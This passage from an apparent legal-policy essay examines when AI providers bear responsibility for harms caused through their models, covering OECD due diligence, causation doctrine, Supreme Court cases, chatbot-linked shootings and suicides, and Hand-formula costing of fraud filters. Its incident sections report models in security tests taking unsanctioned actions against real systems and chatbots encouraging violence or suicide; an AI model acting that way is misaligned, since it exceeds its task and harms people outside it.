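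If responsibility depended only on the control a provider has when the harm occurs, the provider could reduce its responsibility by choosing not to monitor or by publishing weights early. A better test is how much control the provider could reasonably have kept or arranged. Sometimes that will be none, because the benefits of an open release justified giving up control.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so when the model's dangers are still unclear, the provider has a strong reason to offer it as a hosted service first and decide later whether to publish the weights. This reason is weaker if equally capable open models already exist, because people who want to misuse such a model can download one of those instead.

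### Influence under the UN and OECD schemes

Companies in other industries have long had to decide what to do about harm by suppliers and customers they do not control. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set out a widely used answer, which distinguishes between a company causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship without contributing to it. The principles create no new legal obligations and concern only harm to human rights, but these distinctions are useful more generally.

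A company that causes a harm should stop it. One that contributes to a harm should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. Leverage means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. If the company is only directly linked to the harm through a business relationship, what it should do depends on its leverage, how much it needs the relationship, how severe the harm is and whether ending the relationship would also harm people. In the clinic case, suddenly cutting off the software firm might leave patients elsewhere without a service they rely on.

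Under these principles, having little leverage does not end a company's responsibility. The company should try to gain more, perhaps by offering incentives or joining with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship. Ruggie (2016), who drafted the principles, wrote that ending it must be an option, particularly if severe abuses continue without evident progress in a reasonable time.

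The OECD applied the same scheme to AI in guidance published on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. This guidance is also voluntary. In one of its examples, a company sells a system for monitoring workers that can flag negative remarks about their employer. A customer with a bad record uses it to identify and dismiss people it believes are organising a union. The OECD says the seller contributed to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made abuse more likely.

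In a variation, an academic institution gets the same system to study productivity, but also uses it to monitor its staff without their consent. The OECD says the seller did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the stated use was unlikely to cause harm and nothing suggested that the institution was a risky customer. This seems a little generous to the seller. The system still lacks the safeguards whose absence counted against the seller in the first version, and a seller can expect some respectable customers to misuse a tool that makes misuse easy.

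A company's involvement can also change over time. The OECD describes a firm that buys training data from a supplier whose workers suffer mental harm from labelling graphic images. At first the firm is only directly linked to the harm, but it may come to contribute if it keeps buying and does nothing. By the same reasoning, the provider in the clinic case might begin as directly linked and become a contributor if it kept serving the model without objection after learning that the firm had removed the warning. Until it notices the fraud, the provider in the scam case is in roughly the same position as the seller to the academic institution. If it then leaves the accounts open, it is much harder to say that it merely sold a writing tool. Its leverage is mostly the power to close accounts, because fraudsters are unlikely to respond to training or incentives.

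The OECD recognises that the provider of a general-purpose model may have thousands of business relationships, and lets it start with the most severe and likely harms. A company that has already sold a system may still be able to withhold updates, customer support or the servers the system needs. The OECD also lists foundation models among possible "control points", places in an industry where a few companies deal with many others. Checking whether those few are careful gives the others some reassurance. But the OECD adds that each company should do its part and that nobody should shift one company's responsibility to others, so the clinic could not skip its own checks just because the provider had done some.

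This scheme is hard to apply to open weights. The United Nations defines business relationships so broadly that a provider might have one with a stranger who downloads its model, but the provider has almost no leverage over that person. The OECD avoids part of this difficulty by counting the distribution of open-source software as part of deploying a system. Publishing the weights is then one of the provider's own activities, and the provider should assess it as such. Most of what the provider can usefully do comes before publication.

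The scheme does not expect a company that is only directly linked to a harm to provide injured people with any remedy, as the law firm Debevoise and the human rights consultancy Enodo point out (2017). A provider that may have contributed to a harm therefore has a reason to describe itself as only linked to it. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, considers the AI guidance useful but says it fails to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment.

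### Who chose the setting

Sometimes a model fails because of the conditions in which someone ran it, and people then disagree about who chose those conditions. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on errors in chatbots' answers before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven products, which collected 151,872 answers in total (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR article, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), about 14% of October's answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, and the figure for Anthropic's Claude was one in three.

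An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the testers had done part of the work through a developers' API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar, which would mean that inactive safeguards explain little of the result. If Anthropic is right, the test may be unfair to its consumer app. But a downstream company building a voter-information service through the API would also get the less protected version, and Anthropic chooses which protections the API includes.

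Providers have sensible reasons to leave some of them out. A tool for checking computer code doesn't need instructions about voter registration, and a downstream company can write its own instructions. But that company has to know what is missing, and the provider is best placed to tell it. The gap predates 2026. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two companies gave the same explanation for their results in an earlier election test. Anthropic said then that its election safeguards would reach the chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later.

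In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs out of 43, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI acknowledged that to some degree "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour".

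Testers have good reason to turn safeguards off to learn what a model will attempt when nothing blocks it, but they then have to contain the model in some other way. AISI (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and says that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's choices do not fully explain what happened, though. It catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions by models attempting the same challenge, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other providers' models, but the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. AISI chose to give the model internet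 access, but Anthropic had trained it, and a downstream company that did the same for ordinary work would be relying on that training.

Anthropic had a related problem with tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into real systems in four incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also had the records it needed to look for more cases. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other incidents as serious, and says the company notified everyone affected.

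Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that a new US government task force told companies in October to disclose incidents "involving their models" immediately and remedy any harm. That wording makes no exception for models run by someone else, although Eastland notes that users as well as developers shape what a model does.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a clearer case of something a provider can control because it happened during OpenAI's own testing, and no customer had removed a warning or supplied a criminal purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites it among recent incidents in which AI systems carried out unsanctioned cyber activity when instructed only to complete a security test.

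Losing control of your own system is different from never having controlled your customers, even though OpenAI could still say that it did not control the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody told the model to carry it out. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's independence can shield the people whose choices shaped it. They propose that courts examine what goal the system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safety measures it had, and then trace these back to developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. This inquiry would lead to the provider, the software firm and the clinic in the clinic case, and almost entirely to OpenAI in the Hugging Face breach.

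## When another person's choice ends the provider's responsibility

In the scam case, the provider may have foreseen fraud and had ways to make it harder, but the fraudsters chose to commit it. The provider's lawyer would argue that this choice makes the fraudsters solely responsible for the loss. American courts once readily accepted this kind of argument. Most now reject it if a careful company would have guarded against that crime, but they allow enough exceptions that the result is often hard to predict.

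### Free and deliberate acts

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is the best-known account of the older idea. When people look for the cause of a harm, they usually trace events back only as far as a free, deliberate and informed human act. If a builder leaves a ladder outside and a burglar uses it to climb through a window, people say that the burglar caused the theft and that the builder only gave him an opportunity.

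On this view, an act does not break the causal chain if the person acted under pressure, did not know the relevant facts or did not mean to do harm. The provider would therefore avoid responsibility in the scam case, because the fraudsters knew what they were doing. It would not avoid responsibility so easily in the clinic case, where nobody meant to give the patient a wrong dose. It would have to argue that removing the warning was abnormal, the other kind of event that Hart and Honoré thought could break the chain.

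In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers compares these two principles, abnormality and choice, with experiments in psychology and finds good empirical support for both. The experiments are evidence about how people pick out causes, but they don't settle who should pay, since someone can call the burglar the cause of the theft and still think the builder owes the householder something. Hart and Honoré accepted that the law sometimes makes people pay for giving others an opportunity to do harm, though they denied that giving the opportunity was the same as causing the harm.

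The older idea has some moral appeal because it holds adults responsible for what they do. A company that must answer for its customers' crimes also has a reason to watch and restrict all its customers. But free choices can be very predictable. A bank that leaves its vault open overnight knows it will probably be robbed, even though nobody is forced to rob it.

An AI agent's conduct is unlikely to count as a free act that relieves the humans behind it of responsibility, because the law does not treat the agent as a person who could be responsible instead. *Acting with AI* (2026) draws on the philosophy of planning to explain what matters when an agent causes harm: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and whether the agent departed from its assigned task. These factors all concern the agent's relationship to people and companies, and can be assessed without deciding whether the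 agent has a will of its own.

### When the crime is the risk

Under the modern American rule, the third party's freedom matters less than the reason the defendant's conduct was careless. *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, quotes the rule from section 449 of the Second Restatement, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law. If the likelihood that someone will act in a certain way is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct careless, that act, "whether innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious, or criminal", does not excuse the defendant. A security firm that forgets to lock a warehouse cannot blame the thief, because the lock is meant to prevent theft.

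The Third Restatement reaches a similar position. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or permits it. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, illustrate section 34 with a car that stalls on a railway line because its manufacturer built it carelessly. In one version, the train's engineer has plenty of time to stop but deliberately hits the car. In another, a sinkhole swallows the car. The manufacturer escapes liability in both versions because neither event was among the risks that made the car dangerous, and the engineer's wrongdoing does not matter in itself.

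This test depends on what the provider did wrong. Suppose a provider released a model without checking whether it gave correct drug doses, but took sensible steps against fraud. If criminals then use the model for a scam, the failure to check doses does not make the provider liable for the scam, even though the scam would not have happened without the release. If the provider should have taken steps against large-scale fraud but did not, the fraudsters' free choice is no defence, because those steps were meant to prevent such fraud.

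Law professors Goldberg and Zipursky think the Third Restatement goes much too far. They object that it treats carelessly enabling someone else's wrong as ordinary negligence, when courts have usually held remote defendants liable only on narrower grounds. One of their examples is a fertiliser manufacturer that knows terrorists can turn its product into a bomb. They argue that, under the Restatement, the manufacturer could owe damages to every victim of a bombing if it failed to take steps that would have prevented the misuse. But in 1999 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer by the owner of buildings damaged in a terrorist bombing, on grounds of both duty and proximate cause.

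The fertiliser case is a problem for anyone suing a provider. Fertiliser is useful to millions of people, and its maker cannot tell from the product which few will use it to cause harm. The same is largely true of a model that writes persuasive letters, but less true of one that gives detailed help with an attack to someone who has said what the help is for.

Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, however, says that the Third Restatement reaches much the same conclusions as the Second in different words. Both readings may be right, because the rule on foreseeable crimes changed little and Goldberg and Zipursky object mainly to a change in who applies it. Judges once dismissed many of these claims, and the Third Restatement's drafters wanted juries to decide more of them.

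Ramakrishnan quotes a comment to section 19 which says that, where the defendant's conduct is ordinary commerce, a judge may first consider whether public policy supports any duty at all. For instance, courts have held that car dealers need not find out whether their customers have valid driving licences. Providers would benefit from similar treatment, but a provider that runs a model on its own servers can see what the customer asks it to do, while a car dealer never sees where the customer drives.

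### Differences between states

Most American courts would hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's foreseeable misconduct, according to *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a report by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) for the research organisation RAND. But some courts require the misconduct to have been especially easy to foresee, and others may refuse to impose liability even when it was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan et al. expect states to disagree about AI much as they have disagreed about guns. They also note that the evidence on foreseeability is mixed. Public discussion of misuse and the safeguards that leading companies already use suggest that misuse is foreseeable, but many of the feared harms have never happened, which suggests that it is not.

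Under California's jury instruction, a defendant that blames a later crime for the harm must prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit that type of act. A provider could hardly prove this about fraud, but it might be able to for a kind of attack that nobody had thought of.

This defence does not fit every claim. In a 2013 California case, someone threw concrete at a truck and killed a person inside, and the plaintiffs said the windshield was defective. The appeals court held that the jury instruction on intervening crimes did not belong in that part of the case, because the attacker had not exploited the windshield's design. Someone who jailbreaks a model does exploit a weakness in it, so a provider would have a better argument for the defence than the truck's manufacturer had.

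Under the jury instruction from New Jersey Courts, a third party's later act relieves the defendant of liability only if it was the immediate and sole cause of the injury. The defendant remains liable if the act was reasonably foreseeable. Connecticut had already abolished this defence where the later actor was merely negligent, but kept it for unforeseeable crimes and intentional wrongs. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) decided that the defence also covers criminally reckless conduct. A provider sued over one incident with victims in several states could therefore face different rules for different victims.

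### Careless enabling and knowing assistance

A defendant that carelessly enables a crime is liable for its own lack of care, while an accomplice is liable for the crime itself because it knowingly helped someone commit it. Accomplice liability, which lawyers call aiding and abetting, usually requires both knowledge of the wrong and substantial help, so a provider may be careless without being an accomplice. The US Supreme Court has recently decided three cases about companies accused of helping others do wrong. The companies won all three, but none was a negligence case.

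In 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute, alleging that ISIS used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this but removed too little of its content. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting the attack. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and their recommendation algorithms matched content to users regardless of what the content was. The plaintiffs had not alleged that ISIS used the platforms to plan the attack.

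This makes it hard for the scam victims to argue that a provider assists fraud just by offering a model to the public. It does not decide whether the provider was careless, because the statute required knowing assistance. The facts also differ, because social media companies mostly pass on what their users write, while a model composes its answers. A plaintiff may allege that those answers helped with the particular crime.

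Even so, some of the reasoning would help a provider in a negligence case. The Court noted that the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers found to be using a service for illicit ends. It also thought that holding communication companies liable merely for knowing about wrongdoers and failing to stop them would ignore the usual limits of tort law. A judge deciding whether a provider owed a duty to a stranger could find both remarks persuasive without being bound by them.

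In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, so Mexico needed an exception, which required showing that the manufacturers had aided illegal sales. The US Supreme Court unanimously found that it had not shown this. Its reasons included that the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who then supplied the dealers, and that Mexico had not named the dealers it considered criminal (The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

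The Court compared this with a 1943 case in which it upheld a pharmacy company's conviction. The average doctor needed no more than 400 small morphine tablets a year, but the company sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 larger ones every month. It gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, even though the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. A provider that offered a bulk discount to a customer it knew to be running scams would be much like that company. One that sold access on its usual terms and suspected that a few unidentified customers were criminals would be more like the gun manufacturers.

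The ruling is little guide to negligence law, because the statute would not let Mexico win by proving negligence. AI providers have no such general protection, although some bills would shield them from claims over what third parties do. Justice Jackson, who agreed with the result, expressly left open whether the same practices could create accomplice liability under ordinary common law. She also stressed that Mexico was attacking practices that legislatures had declined to prohibit, as *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) reports. An AI provider might similarly object to a plaintiff who asks a court to invent safety rules for AI, but Congress had protected gun manufacturers from that kind of suit.

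Cox, an internet service provider, had more specific knowledge than the gun manufacturers. Sony and other music companies sued, citing more than 163,000 notices that had told Cox about copyright infringement by its customers. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* reports their claim that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, and an appeals court agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that Cox was not liable because it had neither induced the infringement nor provided a service tailored to it.

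All nine justices agreed on the result, but not on the reasoning. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", although she agreed that the music companies had not shown the necessary intent. The law firm Knobbe Martens sees potential implications for generative AI services. The implications are clearest for copyright claims over what users do with a model, where a provider could now argue that knowing about infringement is not enough to make it liable.

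Of the three decisions, *Cox* is most like the scam case once the provider has noticed the fraud and left the accounts open. It suggests that courts would be reluctant to call such a provider an accomplice. Victims who sue for negligence need not prove intent, and a provider that ignores fraud it knows about may well be careless. But negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses like theirs. A claim for knowingly assisting fraud would probably avoid that problem, so the Court's narrow view of assistance matters most to victims who have lost only money.

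### A user who attacks others

After a gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025, a woman whose husband died in the shooting sued OpenAI in federal court. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. The company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

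The argument about knowledge depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. OpenAI may well not have known that this man would attack this university. A plaintiff would answer that a careful provider expects some users to ask for help with violence, and that this is why providers train models to refuse. The gunman's prompts matter a great deal, because a user who asks how a gun works without giving a reason is much harder to recognise as a threat than one who describes a plan.

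The argument about warning addresses only part of the claim. American law generally imposes no duty to protect a stranger from someone else, and the Third Restatement keeps this rule for defendants who did nothing to create the risk. The rule would help OpenAI if it merely learned of a plan and stayed silent. But the widow also alleges that OpenAI's product contributed to the attack, and a company can be liable for making a danger worse even without a special duty to warn. She would still have to prove factual cause, which could be hard if the same information was easy to find elsewhere.

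OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The widow responds that this cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The two sides were still arguing over dismissal in mid-October 2026. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed a separate federal suit in August, Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*. Gourley also claims that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, and named more than a dozen OpenAI affiliates as defendants, according to Sutton (2026) in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

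A chatbot can contribute to a crime by encouraging it, which is different from supplying information. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the Replika app that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the plan very wise and assured him that he could do it. Police later arrested him in royal grounds, carrying a crossbow. Krook says the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. In English law, a few approving words can make a person an accomplice, but only if that person intends to encourage the crime. The law does not treat a chatbot as having such an intention, and nothing suggests that Replika's makers had one. A negligence claim would not require that intention, because it would concern how carefully the company built and tested a chatbot that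 agreed with whatever its user proposed.

State governments have also sued. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he has asked a court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by a third party. Eight more attorneys general sued in October 2026. Tech Policy Press reports that they allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. All of these remain allegations. A claim that a company misled the public concerns the company's own statements, so a user's later crime is less of an obstacle than in a victim's suit. A state that wins might also get a court order changing the company's behavior, which could matter more to future victims than damages would.

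### Acting on a specific threat

A provider sometimes learns that a particular user may be about to hurt someone. The leading American precedent for a duty to act on such knowledge is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient, Prosenjit Poddar, told his doctors at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors notified the campus police, who questioned and released him. He then killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens.

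In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four that recognise no such duty. She proposes a narrow version of this duty for AI companies. It would apply when automated systems flag a conversation as dangerous, and might require the company to restrict the account or alert the authorities. No court has settled whether AI companies have such a duty.

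Lior's main example is a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which nine people died, including the 18-year-old attacker. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Staff considered telling the police but decided not to, because the conversations did not meet the company's threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Lior calls the case relatively straightforward, since software had flagged the conversations and people had reviewed them. The case is straightforward as to what OpenAI knew, but it is much less clear whether a warning would have prevented an attack eight months later, which a plaintiff in an American court would have to prove.

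The strongest objection concerns false alarms. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and a provider has far more users than a therapist has patients. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that its software flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. These figures are invented, but any system looking for something so rare will have a similar problem. Human reviewers can discard most of the false alarms, but they will also make mistakes, and a visit from armed police can endanger an innocent user, such as a novelist writing about an attack.

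Privacy is the other serious objection. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. A broad duty to report would encourage companies to read more of this and pass more of it to governments. Lior suggests that the duty is easier to justify for technology companies than it was for therapists, because the companies face weaker confidentiality rules and therapists must break a professional promise. But users may have confided in a chatbot because they assumed nobody was listening, and weak legal protection does not show that they would accept being reported.

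A duty that depends on knowledge gives companies another reason not to look, though Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness. Her narrow version still seems more workable than a general duty to search for dangerous users. A provider that has already found a credible threat against a named person cannot object that the duty requires it to monitor everyone, and a false alarm is much less likely than with vague talk of violence.

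Any such duty would fit some providers better than others. The publisher of an open-weight model never sees users' conversations. When a downstream company runs the product, the provider may see a conversation without knowing who the user is, and the downstream company will usually be better able to identify the user and get help.

### A user who harms himself

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that ended the responsibility of anyone who had contributed to it, unless the defendant had custody of the person or had caused the person's loss of self-control. By Hart and Honoré's own conditions, this rule can be too harsh, because a frightened or deluded person's choice may not be free or informed. It is least likely to be either when the defendant's product helped to produce the delusion.

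In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that her son became dependent on a role-playing chatbot, had sexual conversations with it and killed himself as a result. A federal court in Florida let her negligence claim proceed in 2025, which shows that such a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss. According to the AI policy organisation Fathom, the court relied on her allegation that the developers knew of the risks and so created a foreseeable danger by releasing the chatbot to the public. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the companies had been careless or had caused the death.

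Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death in a California court in August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to his own misuse of ChatGPT. This is the hardest kind of case for the argument that another person's choice ends the provider's responsibility, because the person who chose is also the victim. The argument would be stronger if a healthy adult had deceived the model to get around its safeguards. The complaint alleges that the model encouraged a vulnerable teenager, and if a jury believes that, his choices look more like the danger the safeguards were meant to prevent.

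In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model actively encourages a user to commit suicide, and Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that the family should recover damages without proving fault. In another, a user truthfully says he is a lawyer researching AI liability, discusses hypothetical cases with the model, learns something about suicide methods and later kills himself. Ramakrishnan cannot imagine a court holding the developer strictly liable for that death. The lawyer's family could still sue in negligence, but they would have to explain what a careful provider would have done differently. If a careful provider had to refuse all discussion of suicide, researchers and worried relatives would also lose a source of help.

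When the only person in danger is the user, the provider has no third party to warn, but it might take other steps. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son Jonathan to kill himself so that Jonathan and the chatbot could be together. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior suggests restricting access in such cases, or asking even adult users to name an emergency contact. Restricting an account intrudes less than calling the police, though it could leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. Users who name an emergency contact have at least agreed in advance to who should be told about a crisis.

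### Careless companies and careless users

Another person's mere carelessness rarely ends the provider's responsibility. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, a later actor's negligence does not excuse the defendant if a reasonable person would not find it highly extraordinary. It also does not excuse the defendant if the later act is a normal response to the situation the defendant created, unless the later actor was extraordinarily negligent. This rule is much less favourable to defendants than the rule on crimes, which is justified because people are careless far more often than they commit crimes.

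The clinic's failure to check the assistant's answers is easy to anticipate, because busy people come to trust a tool that is usually right. The software firm's removal of the warning is harder to classify because the firm did it on purpose, even though it meant no harm. If customers often delete such warnings to make their products look tidier, the provider can hardly call the removal extraordinary. The provider has a better defence if its contract required the warning and the firm secretly removed it after promising to keep it.

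The provider might also compare itself with a component manufacturer. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have refused to hold makers of sound components liable when another company builds them into a defective product, partly because no component maker could insure against every possible use. He thinks this concern is arguably even greater for general-purpose models. The comparison fits well if the firm's own changes caused the wrong dose, but poorly if the model would have given anyone the same wrong answer, because the component itself was then at fault.

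A patient who reads a wrong dose and takes it without asking anyone may have been careless. In most states, this carelessness would reduce the damages but not automatically defeat the claim. It should count for little in the clinic case, since the patient never saw the warning and had good reason to think the clinic had checked the answer. A user who reads a clear warning and ignores it has a weaker claim, but the provider should still expect some people to ignore warnings, especially when an answer sounds confident and seeing a doctor is expensive.

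## How much care is proportionate

The only way a provider could prevent every foreseeable crime and mistake involving its models is to release none. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, which leaves open how much a provider should spend on making harm less likely and how many honest customers it should inconvenience.

### The Hand formula

The usual starting point is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor because men from a tug had secured it badly. It drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous evening. If he had been on board, he could have called for help from nearby tugs, which had pumps. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly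 to blame for leaving it unattended.

Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P multiplied by L. Hand did not put numbers into the formula. He noted that tugs were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbour, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

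The opinion also bears on harms that other people help to cause. Hand thought the owner should have expected that others, in their haste, might work carelessly. When other people are likely to be careless, the probability of harm, P, is higher, and a provider must take more care.

Hand also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", because a man who lives on a barge has to go ashore sometimes. B therefore includes more than money. For a provider, it includes the useful requests that a safeguard wrongly refuses. A filter against scam messages, for example, may also stop a bank from writing a fake scam email to train its staff. A provider that leaves out such refusals will underestimate B, though it should not count the fees it would lose from fraudsters. B also includes computing. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts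 the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Multiplying P by L gives the right comparison only if the precaution removes the whole risk. Most precautions merely reduce it, so the test is better written as:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, give the example of a $1,000 accident with a one in ten chance of happening, which makes the expected loss $100. Spending $60 to remove the risk completely is worthwhile. But if someone has already spent $40 to halve the risk, the remaining expected loss is only $50, so spending another $60 to remove it would be wasteful.

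For this reason a provider has to apply the test to each further precaution. If it assesses its safeguards only as a whole, a good one can mask a wasteful one, and the provider may overlook a cheap one that is missing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the broader aim that the company's models should do the world more good than harm. That is a sensible condition for releasing a model, but a very beneficial model may meet it and still lack a safeguard that would cost almost nothing.

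### A filter for the scam case

Suppose, using invented figures, that fraudsters use the provider's model in scams that cost victims $1,000,000 a year. The provider is considering a filter that would stop half of this fraud and cost $180,000 a year to run. It would also wrongly refuse 100,000 harmless requests a year, costing customers an average of $0.70 per request, or $70,000 a year. The filter's total cost, B, is therefore $250,000 a year.

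If the blocked fraudsters all give up, the filter avoids $500,000 of harm and easily passes the test. But some will turn to another company's model or an open-weight one and take the same money from their victims. If 60% do this, the filter avoids only $200,000 of harm and fails.

Now suppose that other providers adopt similar filters, so only 20% of blocked fraudsters manage to switch. The same filter then prevents $400,000 of harm and passes, although the provider's own model has not changed.

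The provider could also add a second layer that halves the remaining fraud for another $300,000 a year. Only $500,000 of fraud remains, so this layer would avoid at most $250,000, which is less than it costs even if nobody switches. Together, the two layers would avoid $750,000 of fraud for $550,000, but the package looks worthwhile only because the first layer is so cheap.

| Precaution | Share of blocked fraudsters who switch | Harm avoided per year | Cost per year | Passes? |
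|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | None | $500,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Filter, no other provider has one | 60% | $200,000 | $250,000 | No |
| Filter, other providers have one too | 20% | $400,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Second layer | None | $250,000 | $300,000 | No |

The filter breaks even when half of the blocked fraudsters switch to other tools, and a provider will rarely know the real rate precisely. The filter's value also depends on how much the fraudsters steal after switching. If worse tools meant that they took only half as much, the filter would avoid $350,000 in losses even with 60% switching. A provider therefore can't dismiss a safeguard merely by showing that other tools exist.

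Wrong refusals can also decide whether the filter passes. Without them, it would cost $180,000 and pass even when 60% switch. With them, it passes at that rate only if the average wrong refusal costs a customer less than 20 cents. That average is very hard to measure, because most customers will rephrase the request while a few will abandon something important.

These sums help a provider decide which precautions are worthwhile, but they don't determine who would win a lawsuit. The fraud victims lost only money, so their claim might fail even if the provider had skipped a filter that was clearly worthwhile. Writing such sums down also carries some danger. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi reported experiments in which mock jurors tended to punish companies for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. This is perverse,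 because a company that never considered the question has been less careful.

### Measuring what a model adds

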